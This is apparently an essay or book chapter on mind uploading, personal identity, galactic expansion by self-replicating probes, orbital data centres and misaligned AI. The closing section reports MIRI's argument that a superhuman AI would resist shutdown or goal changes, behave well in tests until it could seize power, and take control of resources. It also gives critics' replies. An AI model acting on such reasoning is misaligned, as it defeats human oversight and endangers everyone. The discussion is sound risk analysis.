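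Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied integrated information theory (IIT) to pairs of very simple systems, each consisting of a network of on-off units and a basic computer that simulated it perfectly. According to IIT, the two did not have the same experience, whatever the network was doing. The same reasoning implies that a computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, and possibly even the workings of their neurons, without reproducing their experience.

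Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch compare an emulated brain to a simulated giant star, which doesn't bend space around the computer running the simulation. In *Consciousness* (2014) they suggest that the computer would probably break up into many tiny systems with very low Φ, because each digital component connects directly to only a few others. The theory doesn't rule out consciousness in silicon. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain whose physical parts affected one another much as neurons do would be as conscious as a human one.

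If IIT is right, whether the man in Chalmers's surgery stays conscious depends on how the replacement hardware is built. Chips wired together like the neurons they replaced might keep him conscious. But in one version Chalmers describes, tiny devices send each neuron's work by radio to an outside computer. If that were an ordinary computer, the man would stop being conscious, although nobody, including him, would report any difference.

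These results follow from IIT but don't show that IIT is true. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, defend a stricter form of functionalism against it. They agree that a recording of a brain would not be conscious, and that a giant table of ready-made answers could lack what matters for consciousness. In their view, a conscious emulation has to contain the same internal causes as the brain and respond to interference as the brain would.

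Kanai and Ma object that IIT takes a computer's hardware components as its basic units, when combinations of components might better capture the system's own organisation. IIT also assumes that a system can be conscious at only one level of detail. Without that assumption, an emulated brain could have experiences at the level of its simulated neurons, regardless of whether the hardware was conscious at the level of its transistors. Kanai and Ma argue only that IIT's conclusion about simulated minds depends on this assumption, and don't claim to have refuted it.

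### Whether experience requires a living body

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. In remarks quoted by MediaPost, he says that every experience rests on a "fundamental feeling of being alive".

Seth also doubts that anyone could carry out Chalmers's surgery. Neurons use nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a replacement chip would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful by-products of their metabolism, so reproducing their behavior may require copying much of their biology.

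He also argues from energy use. Ordinary computers constantly correct errors so that a program gives the same result on any machine, and this takes a lot of power. Brains run on so little energy that whatever they compute is probably tied to their own tissue. If so, an ordinary computer could only approximate that computation.

Chalmers can accept all of this, because he claims only that if a silicon system had the same organisation as a brain, it would have the same experiences. He also doesn't think biology explains consciousness any better, since nobody knows how neurons produce experience either. Kanai and Ma ask biological naturalists to say exactly what metabolism contributes. If it plays a causal role, another material might play the same role, though they accept that the upload would fail if no other material could.

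Seth's examples count more heavily against an emulation that models only when neurons fire than against one that also models the chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that including the chemistry would take about ten million times as much computing power. Seth says his arguments make conscious software less plausible but don't rule it out.

### Would the upload be you?

Chalmers points out that an upload could be conscious without being you. An exact twin would have the same organisation and the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed you and spared the twin, you would still be dead.

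On the psychological view, a later person is you if their memories, intentions and character develop from yours in the right way. On the bodily view, you survive only if your living brain or body does. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that psychological continuity, which he called relation R, is what matters, rather than survival in the strict sense. You could have relation R with more than one future person.

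A clinic could upload a man named Dave in several ways. The table shows what each view implies:

| | Psychological view | Bodily view | Parfit's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the brain and start one copy | Dave survives | Dave dies | Dave keeps what matters |
| Leave the brain alone and start one copy | Dave and the copy both qualify, but they can't both be him | Dave survives and the copy is someone new | Dave has what matters twice over |
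| Replace the brain gradually | Dave survives | Dave dies along the way, unless a brain can change its material and remain the same brain | Dave keeps what matters |

Chalmers gives one argument against destructive uploading and one in favour. In the argument against, a clinic uploads Dave without harming his brain. Dave goes home to his family, and it seems obvious that the copy in the computer, DigiDave, is not him. If so, it's hard to see how killing Dave could turn DigiDave into him. One reply is that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, so DigiDave is Dave only if the original is gone. But this makes a person's survival depend on what happens to somebody else.

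The argument that an upload would be the same person begins with gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace Dave's brain at one percent a month. If he is the same person after each operation as he was before it, then he is still Dave when the whole brain has been replaced. Anyone who denies this has to say either that one small operation killed him or that he died gradually. If he stays conscious throughout, a single stream of experience also seems to connect him to the original Dave. If the surgeons then cut the time for the whole process to hours, then minutes, then seconds, it becomes hard to say why doing it all at once should kill him.

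The two arguments reach opposite conclusions, so at least one is unsound. Clas Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, thinks it is rational to expect to survive gradual replacement but not a scan. His argument for this relies on immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states bring about its own later states. During gradual replacement, each stage of the brain produces the next. With a scan, technicians use data from one object to build another.

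Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, but unsure about destructive uploading. Other philosophers are divided on a similar case. In a 2009 survey he cites, 38 percent of 931 philosophers leaned towards saying that a person would survive a teleporter that destroyed their body and rebuilt it from new matter, and 31 percent towards saying that the person would die. The brain mapping described in the last chapter is destructive, and nobody has a method for replacing a brain neuron by neuron.

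An upload might also need the right body. Zanichelli and colleagues ask whether a generic simulated body would be enough, or whether preserving someone's identity and memories requires copying their original body. People can lose limbs or receive artificial inner ears without becoming someone else, which suggests that a generic body might be enough.

### One person copied twice

Suppose the clinic destroys Dave's brain and starts two copies from the same scan. Copy A wakes in a red room and copy B in a blue one. Both remember Dave's childhood, and both expect to go home to his wife.

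Suppose two computers run copies of Dave's mind, A and B. A and B are two people, because A sees red while B sees blue, and a technician could delete A without affecting B. Dave can't be identical to both, since A and B would then be identical to each other, and neither copy has a better claim to be Dave. Someone who holds the psychological view could say that Dave survives only if there is exactly one copy. In that case a technician in another building could end Dave's life by switching on a second computer, without touching the first.

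Suppose Dave learns before the scan that A will be tortured and B will have a long and happy life. If the clinic were making only A, the psychological view would give Dave every reason to be terrified. It is hard to believe that making B too should remove that reason, since A's pain will be just as bad and A will remember Dave's life just as well. Parfit's view handles this better because it lets Dave care about both futures much as he would ordinarily care about his own.

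Parfit's view is harder to accept when the original is still alive. If Dave made a copy of himself last month and his doctor now tells him he will die tonight, Parfit's view implies that he loses a month of memories but keeps most of what matters about surviving. Few people in his position would find that very comforting. Parfit's view also doesn't settle who would own Dave's property.

### What a mistake would cost

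The philosopher Wang Huaping, of Sun Yat-sen University, combines the doubts about consciousness and identity into a dilemma. If an upload is unconscious, there is no point in its continuing to exist. If it is conscious, its consciousness belongs to "it" and not to "me".

Suppose a million people in a city upload themselves destructively, and the uploads are conscious but are not the same people. The city has then suffered a million deaths and gained a million new residents who wrongly believe they have lived there for decades. That would be a terrible loss for the people who died, but there would still be conscious beings to enjoy the future.

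If uploads have no experiences, the loss is far worse. The city would record no deaths, and its million uploads would say they were satisfied and go on trading and writing novels. If they investigated whether they were conscious, they might conclude that they were. They could make billions of copies of themselves and settle other stars, but nobody would experience any of it. This would be an existential catastrophe, because nearly everything people hope for from the future would be lost.

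Even a careful society could wrongly conclude that uploads are conscious. Chalmers expects partial uploads to convince almost everyone, because people will see friends and relatives behaving normally after the procedure. He thinks doubting that uploads are conscious will come to seem like doubting that people of another race are conscious. He may be right that uploads would be conscious, but the same behavior would convince people even if they were not. Wrongly denying that uploads are conscious would also be a grave mistake, since owners could treat conscious uploads as files and delete or torment them.

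### Why an upload's own word proves so little

Asking the upload would not help much. Evidence favours a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. By Bayes's rule,

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | conscious) / P(report | not conscious).

An accurate emulation of someone who says they are conscious will say the same, whether or not it is conscious, so its claim is almost no evidence either way. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) quotes a respondent who noted that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, remain enthusiastic. Testimony can show that an emulation has gone wrong, for instance if it complains that colours look dull, but it can't show that an accurate emulation feels anything.

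Testimony about identity is no more reliable, because copies A and B would each sincerely say "I am Dave", and at least one of them would be mistaken.

Functionalists can use this point against their opponents. If an emulation without experiences would say everything a person says, then people's experiences seem to make no difference to what people say about those experiences. That is awkward for anyone who thinks a perfect emulation could be unconscious. Seth avoids the problem by doubting that a perfect emulation is possible.

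Research on living brains could provide better evidence. Seth describes ways to measure causal closure, meaning whether events at one level, such as the firing of neurons, depend only on other events at that level. If they do, an emulation could safely leave out the finer chemistry. Otherwise, an emulation without that chemistry would be missing something that might matter to consciousness. But even complete closure wouldn't prove that the right organisation is enough for experience.

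Surgeons might one day replace a small part of a volunteer's brain with a chip and switch back and forth between the chip and the original tissue. Chalmers predicts that the volunteer would report no change, but accepts that this would not prove the chip preserves consciousness. Expert opinion does not settle the question either. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, cited in Schwitzgebel's draft book *AI and Consciousness*, 70 percent expected conscious AI by 2100, but several leading philosophers and neuroscientists think it is far off, if it is possible at all.

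### What a cautious person could do

Someone who wants a longer life could rely on treatments for aging for as long as they work, because a person with a repaired body is clearly still alive and conscious. Uploading makes more sense as a last resort. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60 percent chance that uploads are conscious and, if they are, a 50 percent chance that hers would be her. By her estimates, her chance of surviving is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent. If the upload would run for 200 years, she would get 60 years on average.

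That is a good bet for a patient with a month to live. It is also more than the 50 years a healthy 30-year-old might have left, but the 30-year-old can live those years first and upload afterwards. The main danger in waiting is dementia or a sudden accident, which could destroy the memories the scan is meant to save.

If she could choose the method, gradual replacement with chips wired like neurons would fit the most theories. Functionalists and supporters of IIT could expect her to stay conscious, and Weber could expect her to survive. Seth would still have doubts. A copy that left her brain unharmed would not endanger her, but it might create another person with a claim to her life.

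People who preserve their brains have to choose sooner. Chemical fixation suits someone who trusts uploading, whereas cryonics leaves some hope of reviving the brain itself, which Chalmers compares to waking from a long coma. He also suggests leaving instructions for future doctors. His own plan, offered partly as a joke, is to write about uploading so that a future superintelligence will reconstruct him from his records, if only to prove him wrong.

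A whole society should be more cautious than a dying patient. If a million people each ran a separate 40 percent risk of losing consciousness, about 600,000 would remain conscious. But if they all uploaded by the same method, they would share a single risk, with a 40 percent chance that all of them lost consciousness. Keeping a large biological population would guard against that, as would waiting for better evidence before sending only uploads to settle other stars.

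## How a civilization could spread through the galaxy

Some machine has to reach other stars and build somewhere for settlers to live, whether they are uploads or living people. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how humans could send such machines to every galaxy within reach. People would take Mercury apart to make solar collectors, then use the power to launch self-replicating probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find. The title refers to the six hours the collectors would need to gather enough energy for one version of the plan.

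Armstrong and Sandberg were mainly interested in why nobody has seen any aliens. They only had to show that the project is possible, because if humans could spread this easily, older civilizations could have done it long ago. They assume that people will eventually be able to do deliberately whatever nature does, and that any task that can be performed can be automated. Since living things copy themselves and think, Armstrong and Sandberg consider self-replicating machines and AI plausible within the next few millennia.

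### Turning Mercury into solar collectors

The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts. That is about 30 trillion times as much power as people use, which is about 12 trillion watts according to Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). Engineers could capture a large part of the Sun's output with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate mirrors and generators in orbit around the Sun. Mercury is a convenient source of material because it is close to the Sun, has weak gravity and is about 70 percent metal.

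This plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface, which would receive about 9 billion watts of sunlight. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of this becomes usable power and that a tenth of that goes into launching material off the planet, which takes 9 million joules per kilogram. That is enough to launch about 33 kilograms every second. If half of this material became mirrors half a millimetre thick, a year's mining would provide about 130 square kilometres of them.

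The new mirrors would start sending power back to Mercury after five years of processing, and mining would speed up. Because the growth is exponential, the whole planet would be gone in 31 years, most of it in the last four. Less favourable assumptions would add little time as long as the collectors kept producing more collectors. Someone would still have to find a way to cool Mercury's hot core, and some necessary elements might have to come from elsewhere.

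### How much energy one probe needs

Rockets are a wasteful way to reach very high speeds, so the probes would get their speed from a fixed launcher, such as a long row of electromagnets. The kinetic energy of a probe with mass *m* and speed *v* is

*E* = (*γ* − 1) · *mc*<sup>2</sup>, where *γ* = 1 / √(1 − *v*<sup>2</sup>/*c*<sup>2</sup>)

and *c* is the speed of light. One of the proposed probes has a mass of 15 tonnes and travels at 80 percent of light speed. For that speed, *γ* is 1 / √(1 − 0.64), or about 1.67. The energy is therefore 0.67 × 15,000 × 9 × 10<sup>16</sup>, or about 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> joules. Humanity uses that much in a little over two years, and a launcher that wasted half its power would need twice as much.

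The swarm could supply it in about 14 millionths of a second, even after losing two thirds of the sunlight in conversion and half the remaining power in the launcher. Sending two such probes to each of 762 million galaxies would take six hours. Armstrong and Sandberg compare three kinds of probe, which differ in the engine they use to slow down on arrival:

| Engine for slowing down | Launch mass | Launch speed (% of light speed) | Farthest reach (light-years) | Galaxies reached | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the energy |
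|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50 | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80 | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 99 | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

### Slowing down at the other end

A probe travelling at 80 percent of light speed would shoot straight through its target galaxy unless it could brake. There would be no launcher at the other end, so it would have to carry an engine and fuel. The relativistic rocket equation gives the change in speed:

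Δ*v* = *c* · tanh(*u* · ln(*m*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>))

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the mass before braking, *m*<sub>1</sub> is the mass afterwards, and *u* measures how much push the engine gets from its fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg put *u* at 0.084 for a fusion engine. A probe stopping from 80 percent of light speed would then need to be about 450,000 times as heavy as its 30-gram payload. With a fission engine, *u* is only 0.04, and the probe would need a mass of 32 million tonnes. To stop from 99 percent of light speed, it would need more mass than Jupiter.

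The 30-gram payload is supposed to include an AI, manipulator arms and everything else needed to start building. For comparison, a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak, which makes more acorns. A much more conservative design from 1980 has a self-copying part that weighs 500 tonnes and takes 500 years to make a copy. With payloads that heavy, the swarm would need about 900 to 11,400 years to power the launches.

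A probe might save fuel by dragging a magnetic field through the thin gas of the target galaxy to slow down. The expansion of the universe would also slow probes sent to the most distant galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg leave both effects out of their main calculation, which makes it more cautious.

### How much can be reached, and how quickly it shrinks

The expansion of space limits how far a civilization could travel. Distant galaxies are moving away from the Milky Way at an increasing speed, so even light that leaves Earth today will never reach the farthest ones. Ord calculates that this light can reach only galaxies that are currently within 16.5 billion light-years. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those that astronomers can in principle observe.

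Armstrong and Sandberg get a smaller number at 99 percent of light speed partly because they count only bright galaxies. Their probes also coast, and the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. A civilization could get farther by stopping along the way to refuel and speed up again. Slower travel greatly reduces the volume within reach, because that volume depends on the cube of the distance. At a steady 10 percent of light speed, travellers could reach only a thousandth of the matter that light could.

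About three galaxies become permanently unreachable every year, which is only about one part in five billion of the reachable total. A delay of a million years would put about 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and a delay of a billion years about 20 percent. Ord concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by even one part in five billion. If waiting a thousand years raised that chance from 50 to 51 percent, the expected number of galaxies reached would rise by 2 percent, while the delay would put one part in five million out of reach.

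Ord calculated his figures assuming that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. Results from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument in 2024 and 2025 included hints that it may be weakening. If it weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, the limit on how far a civilization could spread might disappear.

The Milky Way will stay reachable because gravity holds it together. It is about 100,000 light-years across, so a probe travelling at half the speed of light could cross it in about 200,000 years. Armstrong and Sandberg expect that two or three generations of probes could reach nearly every star, if each probe built its own solar collectors and launched many more probes. Older estimates of the time needed to spread through the galaxy, based on slower ships, range from 50 million to a billion years. Even a billion years is short compared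 with the galaxy's age of about 10 billion years.

### Assumptions that nobody has tested

No machine has ever built a copy of itself from raw rock. An acorn shows that a small object can contain the instructions for a large one, but it depends on soil, air and water, on a planet where its ancestors evolved for billions of years. A probe on an asteroid would have to extract metals in a vacuum and make computer chips, which people now make in enormous factories with thousands of suppliers.

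Dust is a more immediate danger. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe could survive a hit of that size but nothing bigger. To expect one survivor, someone would have to launch

*R* = *e*<sup>*dAρ*</sup>

probes, where *d* is the distance, *A* is the area of the probe's front and *ρ* is the number of dangerous grains in each unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies they get about 31, and round it up to 40. But everything in the exponent is a guess or a design choice. With ten times as much dust, the same formula would require about 700 trillion probes for each of those galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves name dust and engine efficiency as the weakest parts of the plan.

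They also assume that each probe can pack itself into a shape with a front of one square centimetre. For a 5-kilogram probe, that is awkward but imaginable. A 15-tonne probe as dense as water would have to be a needle 150 kilometres long. A more practical shape would hit far more dust and need a good shield, perhaps a sheet of material flying ahead of it. The authors mention such a shield but leave it out of their calculations. The heavier probes therefore look much less ready than the modest energy figures suggest.

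Braking is just as uncertain. Nobody has built a fusion rocket, and the fission version assumes that an engine can extract 90 percent of the energy theoretically available in its uranium. The engine would also have to start after a very long time switched off. A trip to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, would take about three million years at 80 percent of light speed. By comparison, the two Voyager probes, which have travelled farther than any other spacecraft, left Earth in 1977. Ord suggests that probes could last through self-repair, spare parts or sheer numbers, but nobody can test this for a million years. Trips to nearby stars would be a much easier start because they might take only decades or centuries.

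The lack of any sign of alien civilizations is also evidence about whether this plan could work. If some civilization in each nearby galaxy had launched probes at half the speed of light two billion years ago, probes from 2.6 million galaxies could have reached the Milky Way by now. Perhaps intelligent life is extremely rare, civilizations die out before they expand, or some part of the plan doesn't work. The lack of signs doesn't show which explanation is right.

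### Why living people would have a harder journey

In *A City on Mars* (2023), the biologist Kelly Weinersmith and the cartoonist Zach Weinersmith argue against rushing to settle people in space. They began as enthusiasts, but after several years of research they concluded that nobody knows enough about medicine, ecology or law to start a settlement soon. They think it would be better to wait, do the research and then send a large number of people at once. They also reject the idea of Mars as a refuge, because even after a nuclear war or severe climate change, Earth would have breathable air and much better protection from radiation than Mars.

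Radiation alone would make long journeys hazardous. On its way to Mars, an instrument aboard NASA's Curiosity rover measured about 1.8 millisieverts a day. At that rate, an astronaut would reach NASA's career limit of 600 millisieverts in eleven months. Settlers on Mars could shelter underground, but passengers on a starship would have to carry their shielding. Without better shielding, they would receive about 28 sieverts on a trip to the nearest star, which would take 42 years at a tenth of light speed.

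A settlement also needs children. No one has conceived or given birth in space, and no one knows whether a child would develop normally in the gravity of Mars, which is 38 percent of Earth's. The Weinersmiths want researchers to study several generations of animals first, because the alternative is to experiment on babies. Spinning a spacecraft can imitate gravity, but one that turned twice a minute would have to be about 450 metres wide to match Earth's.

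The best-known attempt to keep people alive in a sealed ecosystem was Biosphere 2 in Arizona, where eight people spent two years from 1991. They grew most of their food but went hungry. The oxygen level fell from about 21 percent to 14 percent, and the managers had to pump in more, but a starship crew would have no outside supply. The experiment was small and researchers could do better, but hardly anyone has tried since on a similar scale.

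Ending aging would make the trip easier because the people who left could live long enough to arrive, but they could still die in accidents. At the low, constant risk of death assumed earlier for people who don't age, half the passengers would die during a 990-year journey.

A spacecraft's mass may matter most. A 10,000-tonne ship travelling at a tenth of light speed has kinetic energy equal to all the energy humanity uses in twelve years, not counting any fuel for stopping. A 30-gram payload at the same speed has about as much energy as a large power station produces in four hours.

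Many transhumanists therefore expect machines to go first. A machine can spend a thousand years switched off, and it could carry uploads or build a receiver for uploads transmitted later. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a brain's connections take up 100 terabytes. They calculate that, at one bit per atom, a gram of diamond could store uploads of the entire population of Britain. A newer estimate from Zanichelli and colleagues would reduce that to two to five million people.

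Ord agrees that trips between galaxies would be especially hard for "flesh-and-blood humans". Because uploads may not be conscious, probes might instead carry genetic information and use it to create living people at the destination. That would require artificial wombs and machines to raise the first children.

### What AI would contribute

A probe at another star could not rely on help from Earth. Radio signals take 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so NASA's Perseverance rover already steers around rocks by itself. A question sent from the nearest star would take more than four years to reach Earth, and the reply would take just as long. The probe's own software would have to fix anything that went wrong, including problems nobody had foreseen.

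Mining requires the same independence. Rock differs from one asteroid to the next, so a method that works on one may fail on another, and machines wear out. Ordinary automation works well in factories because people keep conditions steady and step in when something breaks. An AI that could do research might work out a new way to refine an unfamiliar ore, or redesign a pump that kept jamming. AGI would make the biggest difference here, since the plan for Mercury assumes that machines can already do all of this without people.

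If factories could build more factories, industry in space could also grow very fast. A 100-tonne factory would have to double about 62 times to match the mass of Mercury. That would take 62 years if it doubled every year, but more than 300 if it doubled every five. Relying on human workers would greatly slow this growth because each one needs air, food and transport into space, and takes about twenty years to grow up.

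Parts that the factories couldn't make would also slow expansion. Suppose the factories could make 99 percent of their own mass, and only chips and a few other complicated components came from Earth. The first 100 tonnes of new equipment would need one tonne from Earth, but a billion tonnes would need ten million, far more than all the rockets in history have launched. AI would help greatly if it found simpler designs for these parts, so that machines could make them from local material.

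AI would not remove the physical delays. Cargo takes months to travel between planets, molten metal takes time to cool, and an engine meant to last ten thousand years needs long testing even if a superintelligence designed it. The 31-year estimate for Mercury starts only after someone has built mining machines that can run, repair and copy themselves, so it doesn't predict a date.

### What companies had planned and done by late 2026

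SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over his AI company xAI in February 2026. Musk said that AI would soon need more electricity than people could easily supply on Earth, and that the answer was to put data centres in orbit. That month he also said that SpaceX, which had aimed since its early days to build a city on Mars, would try to build one on the Moon first.

A few days before the merger, SpaceX had applied to launch up to a million satellites carrying computers. In a public notice about the application, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC (2026)) quoted the company's description of the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". On the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's scale, a level II civilization uses all the power of its star. Even if every satellite produced a megawatt, a million of them would capture only about one part in 400 trillion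 of the Sun's output.

The commission approved the system, called Starmind, on 25 November 2026. Musk expects the first launches in the third quarter of 2027 (UA.News, *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). SpaceX has to put 100,000 satellites in orbit by November 2035 and 500,000 by November 2038, and finish by November 2040. To launch all one million on that schedule, SpaceX would have to average more than 200 satellites a day for thirteen years. Each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres long (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026).

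Rivals have similar plans. UA.News reports that Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has applied to launch 51,600 satellites, and that Google and the startup Starcloud are working on orbital data centres. In the right orbit, solar panels get sunlight almost all the time, and nobody has to buy land or wait for a grid connection. Cooling is harder than on the ground, because a computer in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. To radiate one megawatt of heat at 27°C, even a perfect two-sided radiator would need an area of about 1,100 square metres.

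The results so far are much smaller. Starcloud put a single Nvidia data-centre chip in orbit in November 2025 and ran AI models on it, and Google launched an experimental satellite in October 2026. SpaceX has made progress with Starship, the giant reusable rocket it is counting on for cheap launches. In November 2026, mechanical arms at its Texas launch site caught a returning Starship in mid-air, a day after the booster that had lifted it exploded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026).

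Amazon, which is building its own satellite network, called SpaceX's plan a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan". Amazon, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society all asked the commission to reject the application. The Los Angeles Times reports that the objections concerned collisions, satellites that fail before they can be removed from orbit, and debris that could hurt people. SpaceX promised to test satellites at low altitudes before raising them.

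Data centres in orbit could help space settlement by paying for more launches and making them cheaper. But factories on Earth would make all the satellites, so building the data centres would not test mining or self-replication. Work on both has barely begun. Nobody has yet travelled to Mars, though a NASA device there made 122 grams of oxygen from the planet's air between 2021 and 2023. Another NASA mission returned a similar weight of dust and pebbles from the asteroid Bennu.

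### Who would own what settlers reach

The main law governing space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, including all the major space powers. No country may claim sovereignty over the Moon, a planet or any other part of space, by occupation or any other means. Governments are responsible for what their companies do there and must authorise and supervise them. Each country also keeps legal control over the spacecraft it registers.

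The treaty doesn't settle whether a company can own what it digs up. A US law of 2015 gives American citizens the right to own and sell material they extract from asteroids and other bodies, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Supporters compare this with fishing, since a crew can own its catch without owning the sea. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have made such resources the "common heritage of mankind", but no country that launches its own astronauts has ratified it.

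The fishing comparison works for a few tonnes of asteroid metal but much less well for Mercury, because a company that owned every kilogram it extracted could end up owning the whole planet without ever claiming it. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty also has no rules about sunlight, although a complete Dyson swarm would determine how much of it reached everyone else.

Countries are responsible for objects they launch, but copies that a self-replicating probe built from rock at another star would never have been launched from Earth. A lawyer could argue that responsibility passes from each probe to its copies, but no court has considered this. A country can also leave the treaty on one year's notice, and there would be nobody to enforce it a light-year away.

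The Weinersmiths worry about a more immediate risk from these gaps, that countries with nuclear weapons could end up competing for the few best sites on the Moon, such as craters with ice and peaks with nearly constant sunlight. The Weinersmiths would prefer an international system like the ones for Antarctica and the deep seabed. Critics reply that companies won't invest in mining unless they can keep what they find.

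### Whether the first to expand would stay ahead

Probes launched later could arrive first if they were faster. If one group sent probes at half the speed of light and a rival sent probes at 80 percent of the speed of light a thousand years later, the rival's probes would overtake the earlier ones after about 1,330 light-years and reach nearly all of the galaxy first. A group that hurried with poor technology might get only the nearest stars.

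An early lead within the solar system could be much harder to reverse. If two rivals were mining Mercury and each doubled its equipment every year, a five-year lead would give the leader 32 times as much equipment as its rival. By the time the planet ran out, the leader would have taken about 97 percent of it. The leader could then build most of the collectors and launch most of the probes, unless the two had agreed on a division beforehand or the rival could threaten to destroy the leader's equipment.

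Armstrong and Sandberg think that fear of rivals could push even an unambitious civilization to expand. It might be happy to leave other galaxies empty but still want to keep an enemy from using them. Since expansion takes so few resources once the collectors exist, the safest choice might be to send probes everywhere to stop anyone else from building there. They suggest these "police probes" could stay in place indefinitely.

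It is less clear whether the founders would keep control. Ord warns that distant settlements could drift so far in their values that they would amount to new civilizations. Armstrong and Sandberg expect less drift, because every settlement would be only a few generations of probes away from home and could run the same software. If they are right, whoever wrote that software could shape the galaxy for a very long time. This would be a form of lock-in, in which one set of values or rulers can no longer be replaced.

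There is almost no physical reason to hurry, since a year's delay reduces the number of galaxies a civilization could reach by only one part in five billion. Most of the pressure to hurry would come from rivals who each feared being second, and an agreement they all trusted could remove it. Governments would probably reach that agreement most easily while none of them knows who would win. Once one side had machines that could copy themselves, it would have much less to gain from sharing.

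## How misaligned AI could end or take over these goals

An agreement between governments to share the solar system would not bind an AI that none of them controlled. Such an AI could fill the galaxy with probes while the people who had hoped to travel there were dead or had no say. People could also lose control gradually while every AI kept doing its job, or lose it to a few rulers whose AI obeyed them perfectly.

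### The argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, their central claim is that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build. MIRI's *The Problem*, a separate text from the same year, gives the reasoning in detail:

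1. AI will not stop at human ability. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, went from knowing nothing to outplaying every human in three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons fire, and it is easier to add computers than to grow a bigger brain.
2. An AI that can finish long, difficult projects will pursue goals persistently. It needs no feelings to do this. The chess program Stockfish changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them, but it never stops trying to win.
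3. The goals will be the wrong ones. Engineers do not write an AI's aims line by line. They adjust a huge network of numbers until the AI behaves well in training, and many different aims could produce the same good behaviour. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but people ended up wanting sweet and fatty food, which once kept them healthy and now often makes them ill.
4. Resources and control help with almost any goal. An AI can't achieve its goal if people switch it off or give it a different one, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to stop people from building a rival.
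5. The AI would win. As a minimum, MIRI pictures a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as people do, and so get through about two hundred years of thinking every week. Experiments would slow them down, but they would find ways to need fewer of them.

A misaligned AI might kill people without having anything against them. For example, factories that copied themselves could make the Earth too hot to live on within months. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how it would happen. Their book includes one possible story, but they write in *Resources for Part II*, one of its online supplements, that the story isn't a prediction. People can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing how it will come about, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to Stockfish but not know which moves will do it.

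Critics mostly dispute the claim that the AI would have the wrong goals. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who doesn't believe a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. MIRI answers that an AI can understand people's values without sharing them. It could pass any ethics test its developers set, and if it planned to seize power, it would have good reason to behave well until it could succeed. Developers can't safely test what it would do with a real chance to take over.

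That answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make this objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists among the critiques of the book. They think a theory about future superintelligence deserves belief only if it also makes predictions we can test on existing AI.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, nobody would be left to benefit from anti-aging treatments. Cryonics patients would thaw once the liquid nitrogen ran out. Uploads would be no safer than people with biological bodies, because the AI could use their computers for something else, and backups would help only if someone wanted to run them.

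A misaligned AI would probably still expand into space. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs no people, and an AI seeking more energy would have the same reasons to take Mercury apart. In *Losing the Future*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a future in which every star within ten thousand light-years is enclosed in solar collectors and "nobody and nothing" is happy about it.

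### Why an AI that took over might let people live

An AI would give up very little by sparing people, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano points out in the discussion below Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*. He guesses that keeping the Earth habitable would delay an AI's expansion by something closer to a month than a year. By Ord's figures, a month's delay puts only about one part in 60 billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach.

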